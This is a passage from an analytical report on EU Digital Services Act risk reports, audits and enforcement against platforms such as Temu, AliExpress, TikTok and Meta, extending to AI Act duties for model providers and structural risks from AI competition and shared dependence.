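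Many companies changed their methods in 2026, so even a single company's scores may not be comparable from year to year. According to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), Meta changed how it ranks risks, and TikTok, Bing, Shein, Pornhub and XVideos changed their measurements or scoring. If a platform rates a risk 4 out of 5 one year and "medium" the next, the risk may have fallen, or the company may have changed its thresholds. The company could show which by publishing the score under both methods for one year.

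Meta also merged its Facebook and Instagram assessments into one report with 45% fewer pages. The two reports had been nearly identical, so cutting the repetition alone would remove almost half the pages. The bigger problem is probably that a merged assessment gives Meta even less reason to ask what is particular to Instagram, which Reich and Calabrese had wanted it to do.

Companies can have good reasons to change their methods, and Eder's loop depends on them doing so when critics find a fault. But defenders also need stable measurements to show that the loop is reducing harm.

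### What the auditors were willing to judge

The 2026 audits include some firm verdicts. Pornhub again refused to check the age of every visitor, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and, as Scott and Jahangir report, found Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row. FTI therefore did judge a contested question, how to weigh children's safety against adults' privacy, but it had a standard to apply because EU officials had already called for such age checks.

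FTI also disagreed with AliExpress, the Chinese online marketplace. AliExpress rated its fraud risk as "very low", but FTI found that the company had not shown that its measures against illegal, unsafe and suspected counterfeit products were effective enough. Fraud and the sale of such products are not quite the same risk, and the missing evidence does not prove that the measures failed. Still, FTI asked about results and did not just check that a procedure existed. This counts against the view that auditors simply approve their clients' paperwork.

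Other auditors declined to assess some areas because regulators were investigating them. At TikTok, KPMG left out the protection of minors, transparency duties and tools for reporting illegal content, which were under investigation in Brussels or Dublin. Deloitte left out seven areas at Shein, including how the company explains its recommendation systems and lets users change them. It said that it could not obtain all the relevant information about the Commission's confidential proceedings.

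An auditor can test whether a reporting button works without seeing the Commission's file, though caution is understandable when the regulator knows more and may soon reach its own conclusion. Auditors who decline to give an opinion also protect themselves from being contradicted later, as Power's theory of secondary risk would predict. As a result, the audit is missing in the areas where officials already suspect a breach and where users would most want an independent opinion.

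None of these disputes was about civic discourse. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) helps explain why. In the 2025 audits, platforms consistently did well on the duty to keep the documents behind their assessments, which auditors can check easily. The exception was X, whose auditor reached "no conclusion" because it could not verify that X had kept the necessary documents, or had produced them in the first place. The duties to identify and reduce systemic risks are far more open-ended, and auditors' conclusions on them varied.

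### The regulators' overview

Regulators could have used the reports to show companies what a good assessment looks like. Article 35 requires the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators, to publish a yearly report with the Commission on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks and the best practices for reducing them. The first appeared in late 2025.

Watolla, of the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society, compared the Board's report with the social media platforms' own reports from the first two rounds. She found a summary with very little assessment. The Board grouped the risks under the DSA's four headings but did not show which risks were more common on particular services or in particular countries. It listed safeguards without considering whether they were effective or proportionate, and stated that these were not necessarily good practices. Readers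 could not trace most claims to a source.

One of Watolla's objections seems mistaken. She argues that the Board covered only harms that had already happened and ignored foreseeable ones. But she quotes a sentence saying that the report "does not present an overview of risks that would have materialised", which seems to mean that the Board described possible risks without confirming that any had occurred. If so, the report has a different weakness, because readers cannot tell from it which dangers are real.

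Liberties and EPD add that the Board largely repeated the companies' account, in which outsiders misuse a neutral service. They worry that companies will take the lack of criticism as permission to continue. A public authority presenting the companies' idea of risk as its own would be an early form of legal endogeneity. The evidence is mixed, because the Board also discussed how recommendation algorithms may promote harmful content. Tech Policy Press notes that officials expected later editions to use more information from outside the companies.

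Eder would defend some of the Board's restraint, since he does not want public authorities to define good public debate. But the Board could have compared the companies' evidence without defining good debate. For instance, it could have listed which platforms had measured the effect of their safeguards and which had only described them.

The second report of the European Board for Digital Services (2026), adopted on 1 July 2026, opens with a section on risk management as a "key safeguard" for minors. This is the area in which companies' own reports have changed most. Most companies compared their 2026 safeguards with the Commission's guidelines on minors, which Scott and Jahangir contrast with the year before. Snapchat added to its assessment the risks that children under 13 get onto the service and that criminals recruit young users. Companies therefore respond when an authority tells them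 fairly precisely what it expects. This supports defenders who want guidance and benchmarks more than those who hope that an open procedure will produce the standards by itself.

### Whether outsiders change the reports

Eder's defence depends on companies responding to criticism, and there is little evidence that they do. ECNL found that platforms had not addressed published research by Amnesty International, the Polish Panoptykon Foundation, Liberties and EPD, even to reject it. Facebook named the subjects it had consulted on, such as women's safety, but did not report what anyone had told it. X mostly consulted governments and the police.

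In at least one case, however, a company's risk assessment included a weakness that an outside group had found in its advertising system. In its 2026 report, Meta described evidence from Maldita, a Spanish-language fact-checking organisation, that almost 60 fraudulent pages had bought more than 570 adverts on Facebook and Instagram. The adverts got nearly a million views, and almost half ran for four hours or less to avoid detection. Fraud is an easier subject than civic discourse, though, because people generally agree that it is bad.

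The reports may be more useful for helping researchers decide which internal data to request from platforms. Svea Windwehr of the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Magdalena Jozwiak of the DSA Observatory, a research project at the University of Amsterdam, both thought so in a discussion led by Jahangir (2025), *Evaluating the First Systemic Risk and Audit Reports*. Windwehr nevertheless called the reports a compliance exercise from which she had not expected much. ECNL is less hopeful about data requests, because few campaign groups can analyse such data and platforms often make access difficult or refuse it.

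### What the public version cannot show

Critics who read only a company's public report could be underestimating how good its assessment was. The Commission, for example, may have read the figures that X removed from the public version.

*Measuring Risk I*, by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, compares what Meta and TikTok published under the DSA with evidence from US lawsuits about harm to minors, such as compulsive use and lost sleep. It identifies critical gaps between how the two companies describe risks in public and what they do to reduce them. The lawsuit evidence is biased too, because the people suing choose documents that help their case. But companies also choose what goes into their risk reports, and outsiders can't check those reports against internal documents until a court forces disclosure.

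Even old reports are hard to get. The Commission had held X's first assessment since September 2023 and refused to release it. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2025), the non-binding finding mentioned earlier, concerned this refusal. According to The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman blasts EU executive for withholding key social media risk report* (2026), the Ombudsman upheld the finding of maladministration in May 2026, arguing that scrutiny of platforms like X is more than a private interest.

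DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* reviewed the votes in Romania, Germany and Poland in 2024 and 2025. It concluded that the public still knows too little about what happens on platforms around elections to judge whether their safeguards are sufficient. Without that information, neither critics nor companies can show whether the measures worked.

### What AI providers have published

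Providers of AI models have to disclose less, and their public documents are mostly safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for, and system cards, which report the tests on a particular model. The frameworks from 2025 concentrated on a few severe dangers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would address it in other ways, such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigning. Three months later, the final Code of Practice made assessing harmful manipulation compulsory. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework that September.

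The system cards do cover some rights issues. The 2025 cards for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 both reported tests for social bias. Such a test might describe two people without saying which of them did something wrong, then check whether the model picks the one who fits a stereotype. Anthropic also tested for political bias. Both companies could therefore measure at least some kinds of discrimination, which weakens the argument that providers lack the methods to assess it.

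But neither company's framework set a level of bias that would stop a release, though both set such a limit for help with biological weapons. In the earlier recruitment example, a provider could publish the six-point gap without saying whether it is acceptable, which is the contested part of the decision.

The published documents addressed risks to democracy mostly through rules for customers, such as OpenAI's limits on campaigning. These rules target deliberate misuse, so they do not cover the earlier example of a chatbot that works as intended but oversimplifies a pension reform.

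A public framework that does not mention discrimination does not show how the provider carried out the wider search under Measure 2.1 of the Code. The provider may have studied discrimination and had good reasons to exclude it, or it may have barely looked. The AI Office can request the documents and find out, but applicants whom the model rejected cannot.

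## Does enforcement give the duties substance?

The Commission can read the figures that companies remove from their public reports, have a platform's products tested, and fine a company whose assessment is weak. If it does so regularly, the criticism that the duties are empty procedure becomes much weaker.

By early December 2026 the Commission had fined three companies a total of €870 million under the DSA. Of this, €750 million was for breaches of the risk duties in Articles 34 and 35, in two cases about illegal goods on Chinese marketplaces. The Commission has also investigated TikTok, X and Meta over elections and civic discourse, but its list of enforcement actions, updated on 6 November 2026, shows no finding on those subjects.

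### Which duties the cases concern

A case begins when the Commission opens formal proceedings. If the investigation supports its suspicions, the Commission sends the company preliminary findings, which explain the alleged breach and which the company can answer. The case can then end with binding commitments from the company or with a non-compliance decision, which can bring a fine. Most of the findings below are still preliminary.

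| Legal ground | Company | Subject | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk duties | TikTok | Rewards for watching videos | Binding commitments, August 2024 |
| Risk duties | Temu | Assessment of illegal products | €200 million fine, May 2026 |
| Risk duties | AliExpress | Assessment and mitigation of illegal products | €550 million fine, July 2026 |
| Risk duties | TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary finding, February 2026 |
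| Risk duties | Meta | Addictive design | Preliminary finding, July 2026 |
| Risk duties | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" of distressing videos | Preliminary finding, November 2026 |
| Risk duties | Temu | Mitigation of illegal products | Preliminary finding, November 2026 |
| Risk duties | Meta | Scam adverts | Preliminary finding, December 2026 |
| Risk duties | TikTok | Elections | Open since December 2024 |
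| Risk duties | X | The chatbot Grok and X's recommendations | Open since January 2026 |
| Other duties | X | Verification badge, advert archive, data for researchers | €120 million fine, December 2025 |
| Other duties | TikTok | Advert archive | Binding commitments, December 2025 |
| Other duties | TikTok, Meta | Data for researchers | Preliminary findings, October 2025 |
| Other duties | Meta | Reporting of illegal content, appeals | Preliminary finding, October 2025 |
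| Other duties | TikTok | Safety of minors' accounts | Preliminary finding, July 2026 |

Some cases about children fit neither group neatly, because the risk duties overlap with Article 28, which requires platforms open to minors to protect them. These cases include the March 2026 findings against three pornography sites and the April 2026 finding that Meta fails to keep children under 13 off its services. The European Commission (2026) based the Meta finding partly on the company's own risk assessment reports.

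The fine on X was the first under the DSA and caused the biggest political row. The Irish Times' *EU fines China's Temu €200m* (2026) describes fierce pushback from the Trump administration, which accused the EU of targeting American companies and infringing free speech. The decision concerned the blue badge that X sold as a sign of verification, its archive of adverts, and researchers' access to public data. Because it did not rest on the risk duties, it is little evidence of whether the Commission can enforce a vague duty.

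The first case the Commission concluded under the risk duties is better evidence. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, an app that gave users points for watching videos, in France and Spain. The Commission suspected that TikTok had skipped the risk assessment that the DSA requires before such a launch. On 22 April the Commission announced that it intended to suspend the reward scheme. TikTok suspended it two days later, and in August made a binding commitment to keep it out of the EU. The risk duties therefore stopped the scheme, but only because a regulator intervened after the launch.

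### What was wrong with Temu's assessment

Temu sells cheap goods that mostly travel straight from Chinese warehouses to European homes. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) gives three faults in the company's 2024 risk assessment:

- Temu relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service.
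- It seriously underestimated how often shoppers in the EU were likely to come across illegal products.
- It did not properly assess whether its recommendations, and its programme for influencers who promote products, could spread illegal goods further.

To check how common illegal goods were, the Commission had an independent organisation buy products on Temu as an ordinary customer would. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests. Many of the baby toys contained too much of a dangerous chemical or had parts that could come off and choke a child. Customs and market surveillance authorities also found high rates of non-compliance in these categories. The Commission's announcement gives no exact percentages, and the tests covered only some categories, so they do not show what share of all products on Temu is illegal.

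Outsiders had found the problem earlier. Jahangir (2026), in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*, reports that a May 2024 complaint about Temu from BEUC, a federation of 45 consumer groups, helped trigger the investigation. In February 2025 BEUC published tests of toys with up to 240 times the legal limit of phthalates, chemicals linked to reproductive harm. This is close to Eder's loop, in which outside critics expose a gap and the regulator makes the company answer. The process worked without Temu's internal data because anyone can buy a toy and have it tested.

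Temu called the fine disproportionate and said the decision concerned its first assessment and did not reflect its current systems. The complaint about timing has some merit, since the fine came about 19 months after the Commission opened the case. This is also a weakness of the yearly cycle, because a company has usually written a new assessment by the time a regulator proves that an earlier one was bad.

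The first remedy for Temu's bad risk assessment was a better one. In October 2026 the Commission accepted Temu's action plan. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026), Temu promised a risk analysis specific to its platform, "reliable metrics" for its safeguards, and a closer look at its moderation, its recommendations and sellers who manipulate them. It had four months to produce an interim assessment. If the Commission had stopped there, Power and Waldman could have cited the case as an example of a large fine that led only to better paperwork.

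Three weeks later, the Commission issued a second set of preliminary findings, this time about what Temu does to keep illegal goods off the site. A company could not answer these findings by rewriting a document. The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* lists the alleged failures. Temu asks sellers for test reports on only a very small share of products and often does not check the reports it gets. It classes toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk but does not prioritise them for physical checks. A trader whose shop Temu closes can keep selling through another one.

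The AliExpress decision of July 2026 covered the assessment and the mitigation measures, and brought the largest fine so far. The Brussels Times' *EU fines AliExpress €550m as moderation failures leave users at risk* explains that AliExpress judged its moderation by a single number, which did not properly measure whether illegal products appeared on the site or came back in a similar form. For instance, a marketplace could remove nearly all reported toys within a day even if the same toys returned each week under new names. The Commission ran its own tests and found many illegal items that AliExpress had recommended or advertised before effectively removing them. Others stayed online for weeks after AliExpress detected them.

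AliExpress also overestimated how well its systems worked and failed to assess whether it had enough staff. Sellers could avoid its product checks by listing goods in the wrong category.

Edelman's theory predicts that officials will come to accept whatever measure companies habitually use. In this case, officials rejected one because their own data showed that it missed the harm. AliExpress says that the Commission ignored its "sound risk management framework". This reply fits Power's argument because it defends the company's process and doesn't address the toys. The company plans to appeal (Oelofse, 2026, *AliExpress hit with record EU fine*).

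### TikTok's endless feed

The Commission's findings on addictive design are a harder test of the duties than a case about toys that babies can choke on, because many people enjoy the features the Commission objects to.

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) identifies infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations as addictive features. The Commission says they keep rewarding users with something new and put them on "autopilot", which can lead to compulsive use. It also preliminarily found that TikTok did not adequately assess this harm and disregarded signs of it, such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it.

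The choice of indicator can determine whether an assessment reveals a harm. Suppose two 14-year-olds each watch TikTok for 90 minutes a day, one after school and the other from midnight to half past one. Their average daily use would be the same. In effect, the Commission told TikTok that an assessment is inadequate if it leaves out the figures most likely to reveal the harm.

TikTok's mitigation measures did not satisfy the Commission either. Users can easily dismiss the screen-time reminders, and parental controls take time and skill that some parents lack. The Commission suggested that TikTok gradually disable infinite scroll, introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and change its recommendation system. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" in a statement to Gizmodo and promised to challenge them by every means available.

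In July 2026 Meta received very similar findings about Facebook and Instagram. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) says that even the time limits Meta turns on automatically for teenagers are easy to dismiss. It suggests turning off autoplay and infinite scroll by default. The Commission is therefore building something like a common standard, one company at a time, though neither company had received a final decision by 6 November.

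The November finding against TikTok went further into how the company makes money. It concerns the "For You" feed, which recommends more of whatever holds a user's attention, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The dieting videos in the earlier example would be one such case. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that TikTok had named some of these dangers in its own risk assessments, but that investigators thought it had neither analysed them properly nor set suitable safeguards.

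According to ČT24's Czech news report *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*, the Commission argues that TikTok's algorithm may keep showing similar videos after a user taps "not interested", because it gives more weight to how long people watch than to what they say they want. The Commission wants TikTok to give stated preferences more weight and to stop using watch time as a criterion for recommendations.

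A Commission official told journalists that the investigation was "addressing a business model". Griffin had doubted that a regulator could do that under a law that assumes the business will continue. That doubt now looks too strong, although the finding is preliminary and leaves targeted advertising in place. The finding also concerns mental health, and nobody has yet required X to change its default feed for the sake of public debate.

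Enforcement of this kind gives the duties substance, but it doesn't remove the political choice that Griffin describes. Restricting endless feeds can help adults who can't stop watching them but inconvenience those who like them, and somebody has to decide how much inconvenience the help justifies. The Commission made that choice after reviewing scientific research and interviewing experts on addiction, and presented it mainly as a finding about harm. A public authority can depoliticize a choice just as a company can, though a company can answer the authority's reasons and challenge its decision in court.

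### Four reports about scam adverts

On 3 December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* said that millions of fraudulent adverts on Facebook and Instagram had appeared on screens in the EU billions of times.

Meta had not overlooked the danger. It named scam advertising as a risk in each of its first four yearly reports. According to Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads*, the Commission noted that the risk stayed largely the same throughout and concluded that Meta had not learned from the experience. It alleges three main failures:

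- Meta did not look closely enough at adverts that use AI to impersonate public figures and claim that an investment made them rich.
- It did not introduce or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that post scam adverts in large numbers, often automatically.
- It did not give users adequate tools for reporting the adverts.

The finding shows why yearly reports are useful. A single report would have proved little, since any large advertising service will carry some fraud, but four consecutive reports let the Commission compare what Meta knew with what it changed. They also change the significance of the Maldita evidence. Meta included it in its 2026 report, but the Commission thinks the company's safeguards remained too weak.

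Meta "flat out" rejects the findings. Its spokesperson said the company removed more than 159 million scam adverts in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. The 92% resembles X's accuracy rate for labels, because it describes only the adverts that Meta caught and would be the same however many it missed. A more useful measure would be how often users in the EU see scam adverts, calculated the same way each year.

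Griffin and Fornasari predicted that companies would describe such harm as the work of outsiders. Criminals write the adverts, but Meta sells them the space. The Commission wants Meta to verify who is behind the adverts it shows, so it is treating the way Meta sells advertising as part of the cause.

### Romania's election and Grok

Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right candidate, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. Romanian authorities sent the Commission classified documents describing large disinformation campaigns that bots had amplified on TikTok. In December the Constitutional Court annulled the result, and on 17 December the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok.

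According to Gândul's *TikTok riscă o amendă uriașă după alegerile prezidențiale din România*, from October 2026, the Commission is examining whether TikTok dealt properly with the risk that coordinated or automated accounts would exploit its recommendations, whether its rules on political adverts were adequate, and whether it took account of Romania's language and regional circumstances. The investigation was still open almost two years after it began, and its scope has grown to include evidence from later elections elsewhere in Europe.

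The facts are in dispute. Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026) reports that TikTok disclosed in 2025 that it had found a network of 27,217 accounts that used a seller of fake engagement to promote Georgescu and the party AUR. But the House Judiciary Committee's 2026 report quotes TikTok telling the Commission that it had found no evidence of the coordinated network of 25,000 accounts that Romanian authorities had linked to Georgescu's campaign. Both statements can be true, since such a seller may have many customers and no link to a campaign. The committee presents the election's annulment as a warning about political interference. Romanian supporters of stronger enforcement, such as the members of the European Parliament Vlad Voiculescu and Dan Barna, complain instead that the Commission is "unacceptably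 slow".

Under Articles 34 and 35, the Commission has to show that TikTok assessed the risk badly or did too little about it. It doesn't have to settle who should have won or whether TikTok changed the result. In *TikTok risks fine worth 6% of global turnover*, Dumitrescu quotes Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, as saying the aim was a result that reflects the citizens' choice and not any technology executive's preferences. Most people would accept that aim, but a platform can't work out from it how much a surge of real enthusiasm, paid influencers and fake accounts may each contribute to a candidate's reach.

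The investigation has had some effect even without a finding. The Commission says that the proceedings led TikTok to improve how it detects and labels political accounts, and TikTok announced a team of 120 experts for the repeat election in May 2025. In February 2026 a spokesman called TikTok "extremely cooperative", according to Європейська правда's *ЄС відзначив співпрацю TikTok у розслідуванні втручання у вибори у Румунії* (2026). Two days later the Commission published its finding on TikTok's addictive design, so this cooperation evidently did not protect the company in that case. But outsiders can't tell whether the election measures worked, and the Commission has published no reasoning that other platforms could follow.

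The Commission opened its case on Grok, the chatbot built into X, on 26 January 2026, after users made it produce sexualised images of real people, including images that appeared to show children. The Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok's functions to the platform. It also extended its older investigation of X's recommendation system to cover the use of Grok there. By 6 November the Commission had listed no finding.

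The Grok case is therefore only partly contested. Hardly anyone defends sexual images of people who never consented, and images of child abuse are a crime. The disagreement is about the recommendation system, which influences which political posts people see. If the Commission decides on the images first and the recommendation system later, it will repeat the pattern of its other cases.

### Agreed harms or easier cases

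The pattern so far is that enforcement goes furthest where almost everyone agrees about the harm. Fines under the risk duties concern dangerous and counterfeit goods. Preliminary findings concern scams, illegal goods and compulsive use. Elections and civic discourse have investigations only. Several other explanations would produce much the same pattern, and timing is the easiest to check. The dates on the Commission's list allow a comparison of how long each subject took to reach its first finding:

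| Subject | Months from opening to first finding |
|---|---|
| Temu, illegal products | 9 |
| AliExpress, illegal products | 15 |
| TikTok, addictive design | 24 |
| Meta, addictive design | 26 |
| TikTok, rabbit holes | 33 |
| X, Grok | None after 9 |
| TikTok, elections | None after 23 |
| Meta, political content | None after 30 |
| X, civic discourse | None after 35 |

(The last four rows count up to 6 November 2026.)

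The Romanian case has moved no more slowly than the cases on addictive design, so the Commission's silence on it proves little. The Grok case is still recent. The delay in the proceedings opened against X in December 2023 is harder to excuse. They covered the risk of information manipulation and its effects on civic discourse, and nearly three years later the Commission had not said whether X's measures were adequate.

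The Meta case offers the closest comparison because it involves two suspicions about the same company, raised under the same law on the same day. When the Commission opened the case in April 2024, it suspected problems with deceptive adverts and with how Facebook and Instagram treat political content. By December 2026, the Commission had published a finding on scam adverts but none on political content.

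Differences in evidence explain part of this. A laboratory can show that a charger is dangerous, and a company's own data can show when teenagers use an app, but no equivalent test exists for public debate. That gap is tied to disagreement about what counts as a failure. Even with figures on how often Instagram recommends political posts, the Commission can't say whether they reveal a failure until somebody decides how much political content people ought to see.

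Politics may also influence which cases move forward. Both large fines hit Chinese marketplaces while EU governments were trying to slow the flow of cheap parcels, with a new €3 customs duty from July 2026. *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a broader shift from social media to marketplaces. Fining a Chinese retailer is also less likely to start a quarrel with Washington than fining X. Yet the Commission opened the Grok case less than two months after the protests over X's fine, and it issued three sets of findings against Meta in 2026. Fear of the US government also cannot easily explain the slow case against TikTok, whose owner, ByteDance, is Chinese. Politics could better explain why the Commission has not yet fined an American company under the risk duties than why cases on certain subjects lag.

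The Commission may also be choosing the cases it is most likely to win in court. Husovec would allow only content-neutral demands where speech is lawful, and every finding so far is compatible with that limit. The findings on illegal goods and scams do not concern lawful speech, and switching off autoplay or watch time does not depend on what a video says. Election cases would bring the Commission much closer to judging speech.

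Agreement about harm therefore seems to affect when the Commission acts, but it isn't the whole explanation, since the Commission acted on endless feeds even though people disagree about them. It has acted most readily where it could describe a company's failure without first saying what people ought to read or discuss.

### The guidelines on minors

If vagueness is what holds enforcement back, clearer public rules should help. In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines on Article 28, which requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures to give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security. Those words alone do not tell a company whether a 16-year-old's account should be visible to strangers. The guidelines recommend, for example, that:

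- minors' accounts should be private by default;
- autoplay and push notifications should be off by default;
- recommendations should rely more on what children say they want and less on tracking what they do.

The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge compliance. According to CDE Almería, a Spanish documentation centre on EU affairs, it did so in July 2026 when it examined TikTok's accounts for minors. In *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission objects that minors can make their accounts public, so even people without a TikTok account may see their videos. TikTok may also recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any other user.

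This is the most complete example of public rules making a vague duty specific. The Commission consulted the public, wrote a text that named particular settings, and used that text in a finding a year later. The company no longer chooses the standard by itself, whereas critics of proceduralization had feared that it would.

Company practice still had some influence. TikTok had made the accounts of under-16s private by default in 2021, and Instagram introduced a similar setting for teenagers before the guidelines appeared. Legal endogeneity would be a serious concern if the guidelines had only approved such settings. The finding against TikTok suggests that the Commission expects more than the company was already doing.

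The rules also settle a question on which people can reasonably disagree. A 17-year-old musician or climate campaigner may have good reasons to want a public account. Limits on strangers seeing or sharing videos protect most teenagers but reduce the audience for a teenager like this. The Commission has published its position on that trade-off, so a youth organisation can read it and argue for an exception. However, Parliament did not vote on it, and Ebers's objection to writing law through guidance applies here too.

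Clear guidance alone is not enough. The Commission published election guidelines in spring 2024, months before the Romanian vote, and has still made no election finding. The guidelines advise platforms to employ people who know the local language and context, label political adverts and work with national authorities. A company can do all of this and still disagree with the Commission about whether its feed treated the candidates fairly, which is much harder to check than a privacy setting.

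### What the courts have decided

Companies have challenged parts of the DSA before the EU's General Court, which hears such cases first. In September 2025, the court rejected Zalando's claim that the Commission had wrongly designated the fashion retailer as a very large platform. In November 2025, it rejected a broader challenge from Amazon, which argued that the extra duties on very large platforms violated its fundamental rights, including the freedom to conduct a business. The court accepted that the legislature could reasonably regard very large marketplaces as a source of systemic risks, for example because they may spread illegal goods and harm consumers.

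The Amazon judgment makes it harder to argue that the whole system is unlawful, but it does not define a diligent assessment or settle whether Article 35 can oblige a platform to restrict lawful speech. An appeal by AliExpress could let judges say how precise an assessment must be and how much evidence the Commission needs. A ruling would probably take years, since Zalando waited more than two for its judgment. A case about counterfeit goods would also be little help to companies assessing risks to civic discourse.

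### Enforcement of the AI Act

The AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. No fine against a provider under Article 55 had become public by early December, but four months is too short a time for the absence of fines to be evidence of weakness. The DSA's risk duties began to apply to the first platforms in August 2023, and the first fine under any part of the law came 27 months later. At the same pace, the first fine for a model provider would come in late 2028.

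A strong decision under the AI Act might resemble the one in the Temu case. The AI Office could use its power to test models itself, much as the Commission's shoppers tested chargers. For a risk such as discrimination, it might first have to dispute the provider's decision that the risk is not systemic.

For now, the DSA reaches some AI products sooner than the AI Act does. The Commission opened the Grok case under the DSA before the AI Office could enforce the rules for model providers. On 31 August 2026 it also designated ChatGPT, which has 159 million monthly users in the EU, as a very large online search engine. OpenAI's DSA duties begin four months after the notification, around the turn of the year. It will then have to assess the service's effects on civic discourse, a subject that the AI Act's Code lets it examine and then set aside.

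## What the criticism means for governing structural risks from AI

Each DSA case so far has concerned something one company did or failed to do, such as recommending unsafe toys or selling adverts to fraudsters. But some of the harms people expect from AI would not be caused by any single company. A provider could assess such a harm honestly, do what it can about it, and still barely reduce the danger.

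### What structural risk means

Writers on AI have often divided its dangers into misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system does something nobody intended. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that both categories focus on the last step before the harm, and therefore on changing what one person does, such as a criminal or a careless engineer. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which covers how a technology changes the conditions in which people make decisions, and how existing conditions affect the technology.

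One historical example of a structural risk is the European railway system before the First World War. Its interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent account this contributed to the outbreak and scale of the war. Historians still debate that account, but it shows how a technology could do great harm while working as intended. One way to recognise a structural risk is to ask whether the danger would be about the same if a single person or company had behaved better.

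Competition can create structural risks. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, though commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. Leaving the brake on would have prevented this crash but would not have removed the pressure on the next team.

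*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, treats competition between AI developers as a risk of its own. One participant expected market forces to push companies to release models even when they knew internally that severe harm was likely. A more hopeful comment mentioned "very easy things" the industry could do to reduce competitive pressure.

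Dependence on a few providers is a structural risk that can arise without anyone making a bad decision. Suppose that 100 banks each rely on an AI model that fails on 1% of days. If every bank uses a different model and the failures are unrelated, one bank's model fails on an average day, and the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is less than one in ten million. If all 100 banks use the same model, it fails for all of them at once on three or four days a year. Each bank's own risk assessment would show the same 1% failure rate in both cases.

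*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), on British finance, makes the same point without the numbers. A company cannot see the shared dependence from its own position or remove it with its own controls, so individually reasonable decisions become "a collective vulnerability".

### What duties on single companies can reach

Duties on individual companies can still be useful against structural risks, because a law binds all the competitors at once, which can change the incentives each one faces.

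Imagine two providers that can test a new model for either two weeks or eight. The figures are invented profits in millions of euros:

| | Rival tests for eight weeks | Rival tests for two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests for eight weeks | 50 | 20 |
| Company tests for two weeks | 70 | 45 |

Each company earns more by testing for two weeks, whatever its rival does. Both therefore choose two weeks and earn 45 each, although both would earn 50 if they tested for longer. A law that requires everyone to test for eight weeks removes the reward for rushing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe likewise describe regulation and liability as the usual ways to change such pressures within a country, and regulators' lack of resources and competence as the biggest obstacle. The problem is harder between countries because no authority governs all the competitors.

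The AI Act's Code of Practice sets no such minimum. Under Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, each signatory writes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a company that fears its rival can choose criteria that a two-week test will satisfy. The Code does require "state-of-the-art" methods, defined in its glossary as going beyond what providers already accept as best practice, and the AI Office can object to weak criteria. But requiring all companies to follow a procedure reduces competitive pressure much less than holding them to the same standard. The complaint about proceduralization therefore matters more for races than for many ordinary risks.

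One clause of the Code links a company's security duties to what other companies release. A signatory need not follow the security commitment for a model if anyone can already download a more capable one. This exemption is sensible for each company, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. Yet one release of a powerful open model can lower the security duties of every provider with a weaker one, and the clause does not require anyone to assess the combined effect.

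Duties on providers do less to reduce customers' dependence. A provider can make its model more reliable, warn customers in good time and make switching easier. But the surest way for it to reduce their dependence would be to sell less, and it cannot ensure that they have a good competitor to switch to.

British regulators can also use the Critical Third Parties regime, which is for suppliers that much of the financial sector depends on. *The AI Resilience Gap* predicts that the authorities will designate major AI and cloud providers under it. A supervisor with figures from the whole sector could see that the 100 banks share a model. Someone would still have to decide how much concentration is too much, but it would be a public authority.

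### Dependence on a provider under the AI Act's definition

The definition of systemic risk in the EU AI Act seems at first to suit the bank example. Most of its words do:

| Words in Article 3(65) | The 100 banks that share a model |
|---|---|
| "specific to the high-impact capabilities" | Doubtful, and probably where the risk drops out |
| "significant impact on the Union market due to their reach" | Stays in, since the model's reach is the problem |
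| "negative effects on [...] the society as a whole" | Stays in if payments stop, though reach alone would be enough |
| "propagated at scale across the value chain" | Stays in, since the failure spreads from the model to the banks and their customers |

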